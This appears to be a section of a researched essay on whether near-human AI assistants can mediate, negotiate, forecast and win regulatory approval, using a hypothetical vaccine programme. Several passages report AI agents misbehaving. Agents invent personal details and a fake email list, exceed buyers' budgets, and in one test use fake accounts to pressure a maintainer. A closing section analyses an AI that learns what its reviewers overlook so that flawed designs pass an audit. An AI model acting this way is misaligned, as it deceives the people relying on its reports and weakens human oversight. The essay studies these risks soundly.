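There is still little evidence from real disputes. According to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, pilot programmes at the AI mediation company Dyspute.ai are only beginning to produce case data, and the company expects courts to wait for the results. A simpler product has made more progress. Resolution.inc (December 2026) described a system in which each side independently sets the terms it would accept, and the software looks for an overlap. Its parent company reports that at one property management firm, more than half of agreements now close without a human mediator. That figure comes from the seller and leaves out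 disputes that never reached agreement. But the method needs hardly any understanding of people, and it directly addresses the problem that each side wants to hide its limits.

Software like this works best when the parties disagree about an amount of money. In *AI mediator*, Chan describes a 2019 British case in which a system called Smartsettle ONE settled a three-month dispute over £2,000 in less than an hour. Chan argues that commercial partnerships are different, because people may care most about an apology or their reputation. Chan directs an arbitration centre in Hong Kong, and so has an interest in believing this. Still, a health worker whom the ministry blamed for an earlier failure may well want an apology before discussing a new vaccine, and software that finds the overlap between two sums of money can't provide one.

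### When AI agents do the bargaining

Besides mediating, an assistant could bargain for one of the stakeholders. Ali (2026) tested this in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, where a language model played three representatives, each instructed to get the most points for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and all three had to approve it. Otherwise every group got a fallback payoff.

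In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. One representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered a plan worth 77 to its own group, 33 to the requester's group and 71 to the third. The representative facing the loss voted no, so everyone got the fallback, and the proposer's group got ten points fewer than it would have under the requested plan.

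Only six of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, 31 did. Across both versions, voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the losing party vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it. Repeating a vetoed offer would not have changed that party's vote, so the proposer had to offer something else.

A simple count of winners helped a lot, but it didn't make the proposer a brilliant negotiator. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a random choice would have found one about half the time. An assistant of ordinary ability could follow the rule of putting the other party's request to the vote, which would have produced a mutually beneficial offer in all 60 games.

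Ali also looked at removing the veto. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule when interests conflicted, and each of them made at least one group lose points. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. A government that removes vetoes may therefore reach more decisions by making some people worse off. These were artificial games with known payoffs, and the same model played every role. In a real negotiation, an assistant would first have to find out who gains, which is often the difficult part.

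People may also refuse good help. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip had a different private value for each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Players could use an AI adviser in one game, a coach that commented on their plans in another, and a delegate that acted for them in a third. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

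In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, although the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The adviser and the coach made almost no difference. Yet 44% of players said they would choose the adviser next time, and only 19% the delegate. Players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and went back to cautious trades, and a more capable adviser wouldn't have helped those who ignored it. Time pressure may partly explain why players didn't follow the suggestions, because they had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took about ten of them to reply.

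Agents have also made real deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. On average, the employees rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another invented personal details about moving into a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

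Anthropic also ran versions of the market that gave some employees a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals each and got better prices. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice the disadvantage, and rated their deals as equally fair.

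A modest agent could make plenty of acceptable deals, but it did worse against a stronger one. If a rural health service used a modest assistant and the vaccine manufacturer used the best available model, they might still agree, but on a price that was too high without the health service realising it. Near-human skill may therefore be enough to get the vaccine adopted, but still leave the health service with a poor share of the gains. Public price lists, or a rule that both sides use the same model, might help.

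Agents can also agree to things they shouldn't. *BazaarBench* (2026) distinguishes deals that a marketplace records as complete from deals that are consistent with the goods' ownership, their condition and any existing commitments. It also cites earlier work in which negotiating agents exceeded their buyers' budgets. A ministry should therefore require a person's approval, or enforce a simple fixed limit, before its assistant can sign anything binding.

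### Organising an event

Besides reaching agreement, coordinating a project involves booking the venue, noticing when nobody has replied, and keeping everyone working towards the same date. In May 2025, AI Digest asked a group of AI agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents each had a computer with internet access, shared a group chat, and ran for about two hours a day.

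According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, AI agents took 33 days to organize an event in San Francisco, where 23 people gathered on June 18th to hear an interactive science-fiction story and vote on how it should continue. The agents got sidetracked searching for a venue, invented an email list of 93 people, and were still working out how to order pizza when free pizzas arrived. But they made the slides, the website and the sign-up form, and recruited a person to host.

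A competent human organiser would have done this faster and probably drawn a bigger crowd. The agents included o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now old models, so the delays are weak evidence of what current agents could manage. The invented email list is still a useful warning. In a vaccine programme, an assistant that reported 93 clinics as ready when nobody had contacted them could do more damage than one that failed outright, because other people would plan around the report.

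More capable agents bring other risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test the institute ran in July 2026, in which an agent used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. This is a reason not to assume that assistants for coordination are well understood.

### Many ordinary assistants or a few brilliant mediators?

The best argument for ordinary assistants is that many can work at once. Suppose the vaccine programme needs a clinic, a transport firm and a finance office to reach a separate agreement in each of 200 districts. A brilliant mediator who succeeds nine times in ten but has time for only 20 districts would get 18 agreements. Assistants that succeed six times in ten and work in every district would get 120. They could also go back to the other 80 districts, find out why the talks failed and try a different offer.

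This advantage disappears when the programme depends on one agreement, such as the fund's order with the manufacturer, because a thousand copies of the assistant can't hold a thousand separate meetings with the fund's director. In that case, the mediator's 90% is clearly better than the assistant's 60%.

Confidentiality may be another advantage. A manufacturer won't tell the fund the lowest price it would accept, but it might tell an assistant that passes on only whether a deal is possible. The AI mediator in the jersey dispute could see both sides' priorities, which helps explain why its suggestions were so specific. However, the manufacturer has to trust the assistant to keep the secret, and it has good reason to worry if the health ministry runs the assistant. A short program that compares two prices is much easier for an outsider to inspect than a language model, so it may also be easier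 to trust.

Even if the assistants are tireless, the people they deal with get tired. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. A busy clinic manager could then send an assistant to the talks instead of attending.

The clinic might get worse terms as a result. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 Americans divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal. Humans made every decision, but opponents saw some of them labelled as AI. In groups with both human and AI labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Others left them out of deals slightly more often and offered them fewer points from the start. Most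 of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and it remained even when all three players agreed.

The players behind both labels were human, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap. Godazgar and colleagues had expected the gap to shrink when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, but it stayed about the same, at £0.148 per round compared with £0.160 for an AI described as independent. Better negotiating skill might make up for part of the gap, but copying the assistant can't remove it. However, the experiment was a simple game among strangers, and the players labelled as AI wanted a share of the points. People may treat a mediator with no stake in the result more kindly.

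An assistant also has little to offer when the parties need somebody to vouch for a deal. If a former health minister tells the fund that the manufacturer will deliver, she risks a reputation that took decades to build. A new AI system has no such reputation, and running more copies of it doesn't create one. A system could earn trust through a public record of keeping secrets and reporting accurately, but each new version would have to show that it deserved the same trust.

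The American Arbitration Association keeps a person in charge of its AI system for construction disputes. The system summarises the evidence and drafts a decision, then a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, makes any changes and finalises the decision. The process goes ahead only if all parties opt in (National Law Review, *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, 2026). The association's early testing suggests that the system could cut costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25% compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration.

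The vaccine programme could work in a similar way. Assistants would find out what each party needs and draft possible deals, which a respected person would then present. That person would need good judgement and the parties' trust, but not superhuman insight. This suits the single agreement between the fund and the manufacturer better than the 200 district agreements, because a former minister can't follow 200 sets of talks closely enough to vouch for every deal. The districts would need their own trusted people, such as a senior nurse or a local official, and some may not have anyone whom all sides trust.

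## When would superhuman understanding of people pay off?

Ordinary assistants do best when they can ask people what they want, try again after a refusal and work in many places at once. The best case against relying on them concerns campaigns that get only one attempt. Suppose the health ministry needs twelve groups to back the tuberculosis vaccine, and each group's answer depends on who has already agreed. The doctors' association might follow the nurses' union but hold back if it hears from the manufacturer first. The ministry could approach the twelve groups in about 479 million different orders, but it can try only one. An AI that predicted people well enough could compare millions of these orders before the ministry contacted anyone.

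The same ability could also help the AI find the few people whose support decides the matter, predict their objections before they commit themselves in public, or discover a deal nobody had considered. A 2025 fight over home heating in California gives some idea of how much all this could help.

### A 7–5 vote on gas heaters

Electric heat pumps can replace gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that form smog. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, spent nearly two years on rules to speed up the switch. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the rules would have set a target for zero-emission models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 or $100 for each gas appliance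 sold within the allowed share, and $250 or $500 for each one above it. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths. Its board rejected them 7 to 5 on June 6, 2025.

Two changed votes would have reversed this decision about some 10 million appliances. An adviser who knew which two members could be persuaded, and by whom, would have been very valuable.

The members' objections were about money. Janet Nguyen said the rules would penalise people by making household appliances more expensive, and Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said, "I wish this were more carrot than stick." Someone who had foreseen these objections a year earlier could have pushed for larger subsidies.

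Before the board met, a coalition of opponents that included SoCalGas, the country's largest gas utility, persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Starting with city officials was probably sensible, because several board members hold local office themselves.

Right after the defeat, the board voted seven to four to consider less stringent options. There may have been a majority for some weaker rule, and a good enough model of the members might have revealed that undiscovered deal before the vote.

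However, the district's staff had already made numerous changes to address objections about cost, and Holly Mitchell, a board member who supported the rules, called the proposal a compromise. The rules already included a financial incentive, since the fees would have helped pay for zero-emission appliances, especially in disadvantaged communities. The winning side seems to have won with ordinary professional skill. It had lobbyists, a public affairs consultant and a firm that collects emails from the public.

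### How well can AI predict the results of experiments?

An AI could outperform those professionals only if it predicted people better than they do. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 completed US survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match, and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

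Correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the results, so a forecaster who exaggerates everything can still score well. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the version published in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real effects, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. A ministry could use such forecasts to choose the best of ten vaccination messages, but it should halve the predicted effects before deciding how many nurses to hire.

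Language models' ability to forecast study results appeared quickly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts of the results of one large study on emotions and gender. GPT-3.5's forecasts barely correlated with the results (0.07). GPT-4's correlation was 0.89, versus 0.87 for a group of 119 experts.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, ran a harder test with newer models. Vivalt gave models the detailed plans that economists often publish before running an experiment, then compared the models' forecasts with results that first appeared after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between outcomes such as income and exam scores. Predicting the average effect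 found in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

For an action that 15% of people normally take, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 1.9 percentage points. That is also the average gain from the new letters that US cities tested, so an error this large could hide whether a typical letter worked. The errors may be smaller for interventions as mild as a letter. The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. For every model except the oldest, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75–83% of the time.

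Vivalt compared the models with statistical rules of thumb, not human experts, so the test doesn't establish superhuman skill. Human experts may be easy to beat on some of these questions, given how badly they misjudged what would make US cities keep using a successful letter. But an economist had already thought of each intervention and written it down, often at length, whereas a planner for the vaccine programme would also have to come up with the idea.

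Language models' predictions of how people will respond seem to be weakest where adoption is hardest. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments, but worse performance when the subject was ethnicity, social norms or an ethical dilemma. Parents who oppose vaccination on principle raise similar issues.

Models also tend to overestimate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older models simulate the answers of 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in the simulated answers. The models predicted individual answers about as accurately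 as simple regressions did, but they misjudged the effects of the experiment's 11 messages by around 9 percentage points, about twice the regressions' error. A ministry that checked only whether its simulated parents sounded like real ones wouldn't notice this problem, and might overestimate how many parents who believe in the vaccine would book an appointment.

### Predicting particular people

Finding two persuadable board members requires knowing how one person or group differs from another. Good forecasts of average effects don't help much with this, and simulated survey respondents reproduce such differences poorly.

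In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a person's age, sex, education and similar details, and asked them to answer survey questions as that person would. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same details. On questions about American attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method.

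The models also stereotyped people. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers it explained up to 67%. The models would have picked the wrong group for a campaign to target in 50–72% of cases. If the ministry relied on them to find the district that most distrusts the vaccine, it could easily send its best nurse to the wrong place. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, though newer models have since overtaken the most advanced of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

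Having more information about each person improves predictions less than one might expect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies that used "digital twins", models given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers to new questions had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a similar finding, that twins reproduce average effects but provide little information about which individuals differ from the average.

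*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites a more encouraging result from Park, who based simulated people on two-hour interviews with 1,052 individuals. The simulations reproduced their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This may be partly because the questions were familiar. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated answers came within about 4 percentage points of the truth on a question that pollsters ask often, but were 10 to 18 points off on new questions about immigration. Questions about a vaccine that didn't exist last year would be more like the immigration questions.

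These errors don't set an upper limit on what AI can do. A politician leaves a record of votes and speeches that an anonymous survey respondent doesn't, and developers can train models specifically to predict people. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. In studies left out of its training, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before the training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's. This helps a ministry with a modest budget, but it makes the plan of keeping assistants weak less promising, since even a fairly small model can apparently learn a lot of the social modelling that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about.

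### Forecasting what will happen next

Forecasting contests test a broader skill, because their questions are about events in the world. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang had worked on the winning AI for less than 150 hours. But the cup's questions extend only about four months ahead, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches.

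Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

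AI has reached roughly the level of the best human forecasters, at a far lower price. A forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A vaccine programme that couldn't previously have afforded one forecast could have an ordinary assistant buy hundreds.

Choosing a strategy, however, requires answers to conditional questions, such as whether the doctors will agree if the nurses hear first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, now about a year old, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best humans. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Nurses might tend to hear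 first in districts where doctors already like the vaccine, in which case telling them first elsewhere would achieve nothing.

### When somebody is working against you

How much skill a campaign needs also depends on its opponent. A simple formula for a contest between two sides is

success = a / (a + b)

where a is your side's effective effort, b is the other side's, and success is your chance of winning. Effective effort means what the money, time and staff achieve once skill is taken into account. If the two sides are equal, each wins half the time. A side facing three times its own effort wins a quarter of the time (1/4), and it gets back to half by trebling its effort.

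Competition is a serious problem for the claim that near-human skill is enough. If AI persuaders achieve about twice as much per conversation as professional canvassers, a campaign that uses canvassers wins only a third of the time against an opponent that uses AI for the same number of conversations, even though its canvassers are as good as before. The campaign can return to even odds by holding twice as many conversations or by using the same AI. In the second case, both campaigns now depend on a system with a detailed model of people.

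Extra skill is worth most in a close contest. Doubling your effort raises your chance of winning from 50% to 67% against an equal opponent, from 91% to 95% if you were already ten times as strong, and from 9% to 17% if you were a tenth as strong.

The formula assumes a particular relationship between effort and success. A more general version raises both efforts to a power, r, before comparing them. When r is low, luck decides most contests, but when r is high, even a modest advantage is usually enough to win.

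| Your effort compared with the opponent's | Chance if r = ½ | Chance if r = 1 | Chance if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 37% | 25% | 10% |
| Half | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| Treble | 63% | 75% | 90% |

Nobody knows the right value of r for a vaccine campaign. The formula also leaves out the merits of each side's case, although a vaccine that works should be easier to defend than one that doesn't. It treats each side's effort as fixed, but a campaign that sees its opponent hire more staff will probably hire more too. It has one winner and one loser, which excludes compromises, and it can't represent effort that backfires when people find out about it.

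### Did 20,000 comments defeat the gas rules?

The California vote shows how hard it is to measure effective effort. The air district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the meeting, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises its platform as AI-powered, to produce the emails. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people for the campaign.

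It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times first treated them as AI-generated, though it said it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. GovTech republished that version as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign. The Los Angeles Times has since retitled its own page, *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), and the headline now attributes the emails to an "AI-powered platform".

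It is also uncertain how many of the emails were fake. The district's staff contacted 172 of the people named on them, and five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board's vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but had every reason to exaggerate. The board also had other reasons to vote no. The US Attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if it passed the rules. Klink's wider campaign claimed the support of almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. More than 200 people signed up to speak at the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about costs. After the vote, Mitchell said in a statement on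 a Los Angeles County website that industry lobbying had already heavily weakened the proposal. The published accounts establish that the emails arrived and that the board then rejected the rules, but they don't identify a member whose vote the emails changed.

The number of emails is a bad measure of effort. If supporters had sent 1,000 emails and each counted equally, the formula would have given them about a 5% chance of winning. The 7–5 vote suggests a closer contest, so board members presumably discounted the emails heavily or cared more about other things.

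The dispute isn't over, as the board sent the rules back to a committee. A similar fight is under way around San Francisco. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a group opposing rules on gas water heaters claimed victory there after regulators recommended a delay. That doesn't prove the group caused the recommendation, either.

Even if the emails did decide the California vote, they are poor evidence for the value of superhuman insight, because the campaign relied on volume, which an ordinary assistant can supply. A regulator can also defend itself by checking who sent each comment, which is simpler than finding a better persuader. The air district is considering a secure portal for this purpose. In the formula, cutting the opponent's effort from three to one restores even odds just as well as tripling your own.

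### Would a better understanding be usable?

Someone who thinks near-human skill is enough could reply that social systems are too unpredictable for much more skill to help. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and political forecasts may have a similar limit. The tie between professionals and bots might mean that both are already close to that limit.

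But it might equally mean that AI has only just caught up and will soon pull ahead. There has been room above ordinary ability before. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which the best human forecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. An adviser as far ahead of the best forecasters as they were of regular ones could warn a ministry about an objection years before anyone raised it. But the forecast would have to stay accurate once the ministry used it. If the nurses' union learned that the ministry was modelling its members, it might react quite differently from what the model predicted.

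Conflicting interests are harder to overcome, because they remain after everyone has understood them. A utility that sells gas loses business when households switch to electric heating, and it already knows this. The air district estimated that its rules would save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053, which might in principle have been plenty to fund a deal. But those savings would have gone to millions of people over 26 years, and the district had no obvious way to collect them in 2025 to compensate a gas company or a landlord.

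The adviser also needs access to the people it understands. Klink is a partner at one of California's largest lobbying firms, whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company. Firms like that spend years building relationships with officials. A rural health service with a perfect model of the finance minister may still not get a meeting. It could use the model to work out which of the minister's friends to approach instead, if local officials don't already know.

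## Can regulators evaluate a technology they could not have designed?

The medicines regulator can stop the tuberculosis vaccine no matter how skilfully the vaccine's backers deal with everyone else. The regulator's scientists are capable, but a science-only AI that is far better than them at biology may have chosen the vaccine's ingredients for reasons they can't follow. If they approve only what they understand, someone has to explain those reasons in a way they can understand, and the decision may depend on how persuasive that explanation is.

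Besides working through a design to see why it should succeed, regulators can test what the technology does or check a certificate. A certificate here means evidence that is easy to verify even if it was very hard to produce.

### A tank, a trial and a proof

An engineering review relies on understanding. Suppose the vaccine plant needs a cylindrical steel tank, with a radius of one metre and walls five millimetres thick, to hold steam at 0.3 megapascals. An engineer who had no part in the design first calculates the stress in the wall, which for a thin cylinder is pressure × radius / thickness, or 0.3 × 1 / 0.005 = 60 megapascals. If the design code allows 140 megapascals for this steel, the tank has a comfortable margin.

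The engineer then considers what could go wrong. If rust eats away two millimetres of the wall, the stress rises to 100, which is still acceptable. But if a blocked valve also doubles the pressure, the stress reaches 200, so the tank needs a relief valve. The engineer found this danger without bursting a tank, because the formula covers cases that nobody has tried. An engineer who could not have invented the tank can still do this, given a theory that predicts from the drawing how the tank will behave. There may be no theory good enough to predict what a new protein will do in a human body.

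A randomised trial can show whether a vaccine works even if nobody knows how it works. Researchers give the vaccine to a random half of the volunteers and a placebo to the rest. Because chance decides who gets which, the two groups should be similar in age, health and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Neither the volunteers nor their doctors know who got the vaccine, so their hopes can't affect the results. The researchers write down beforehand what they will count, such as confirmed cases of tuberculosis within two years. If 100 people in the placebo group fall ill and only 30 in an equally large vaccine group do, the vaccine prevented about 70% of cases.

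Drug regulators have long evaluated treatments they could not have designed. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works. US law doesn't require an explanation of how a drug works. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) quotes the legal test, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts can fairly conclude that the drug will do what its maker claims.

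The clearest example of a certificate comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. So Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

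The computer first translates the code into a long series of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code passed, and that the proof rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no other unproved assumptions. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran the checks with Claude's help, and one checker took just over three minutes. Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the checks.

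Lean is software, and it has already had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Several groups therefore ran the proof through checkers written independently in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a mistake. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven to be unable to accept a false proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

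Human referees had struggled with a much smaller job. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then organised a computer check, which took about 20 work-years. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that AI wrote out a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this year in 11 days. Certificates that once took too much work to produce are becoming practical.

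### What people still had to check

The computer could confirm that Alpöge had proved a particular line of code. People had to confirm that this line meant the Riemann hypothesis.

The line states that every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from the well-known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge took this definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had already examined it. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether the proof led to other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have exposed a faulty definition.

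Definitions are easy to get wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

A correct proof may not prove the theorem a reader thinks it does. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. For some theorems, just understanding the statement takes a lot of work. One company's AI proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger hadn't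 met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully.

A regulator has a harder version of this problem, because nobody has a formal definition of a safe vaccine. A manufacturer could prove that the software in its filling machine never opens two valves at once, but the proof would cover only the valves as the program represents them, and a real valve can rust open. The human body is even harder to describe. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said that there are good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins, but none of patients (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026). Certificates can therefore settle parts of the vaccine application, such as the software and the calculations, but somebody still has to test the vaccine on people.

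### Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit

Each of these checks works less well if the designer knows how to pass it. This is the basis of another of Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments for keeping human models out of powerful AI.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagined asking an advanced AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers think they have made it safe but aren't certain. They first test it on data about an imaginary city, then on more unusual data to see how it performs. The designs look sensible, and the AI supplies figures and arguments in their favour. The city must then decide whether to build one.

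One view is that the answer depends partly on whether the AI models people. If it knows about trains and tunnels but not what its judges like, the main way to make a design look good is to make it good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that wins their approval but serves passengers poorly. Similarly, a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject may mostly show how well they take exams.

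So a city should want an independent audit, meaning one whose result the designer could not have shaped by knowing how the auditor judges. As a hypothetical example of how much this could matter, suppose an AI produces 200 designs, half of them good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones.

- If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they might also pass 10% of the bad designs. That makes 90 good designs and 10 bad ones, so a design that passes has a 90% chance of being good.
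- If the AI knows what the reviewers overlook, it might get 60% of its bad designs past them. That makes 90 good designs and 60 bad ones, so the chance falls to 60%.

The reviewers work equally hard in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second. The argument matters most when a design that only looks good is easier to find than one that is good, which is likely for the hardest problems.

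Kumar and Garrabrant cautioned that when reviewers spot a flaw, the developers will probably reject the design, change the AI and try again. Developers who do this repeatedly will tend to keep a version whose flaws the reviewers can't see, even though no version knows anything about reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this pressure weaker than screening by an AI that models its reviewers, because it acts only when people reject something. An AI that models its reviewers can screen every idea before anyone sees it.

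The weaker pressure could still be a serious problem if good designs are rare. Suppose only one design in 100 is good, the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, and the reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 designs, they pass nine of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so a design that passes has only an 8% chance of being good. A team that keeps retraining until something passes will probably end up with a bad design. Adding a second group of reviewers, whose comments never reach the developers, would raise the chance to 45% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first group's. A third such group would raise it to 88%. In practice, people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the improvement would be smaller.

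Persuasion can't change how a bacterium responds to a drug, but a designer can still exploit a trial by aiming at whatever it measures. A drug trial might measure lung capacity over one year, for instance, when patients mainly care about living longer. An AI with no model of people could find a molecule that improves lung capacity for that year but doesn't help patients live longer. Keeping the AI ignorant of the regulator's staff wouldn't prevent this, so the regulator would have to choose a better measure.

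| Way of judging | What can slip through | What a designer would have to know to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering review | Flaws that the theory leaves out or the reviewer doesn't think of | What reviewers find convincing and what they overlook |
| Randomised trial | Rare, late or unmeasured harms | What the trial measures, and for how long |
| Computer-checked proof | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended | How people misread formal statements, or a bug in the checker |

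Avoiding human models therefore protects an engineering review the most. It protects a trial less, and it is hardly necessary for a proof once people have agreed on the statement to be proved.

### How much harm can a clean trial rule out?

If none of n vaccinated volunteers suffers a certain harm, such as sudden liver failure, the risk of that harm may still be above zero. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The usual upper bound is the risk at which a trial would show no cases only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n.

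| Vaccinated volunteers, none harmed | Upper bound on the risk | Cases this would mean among 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

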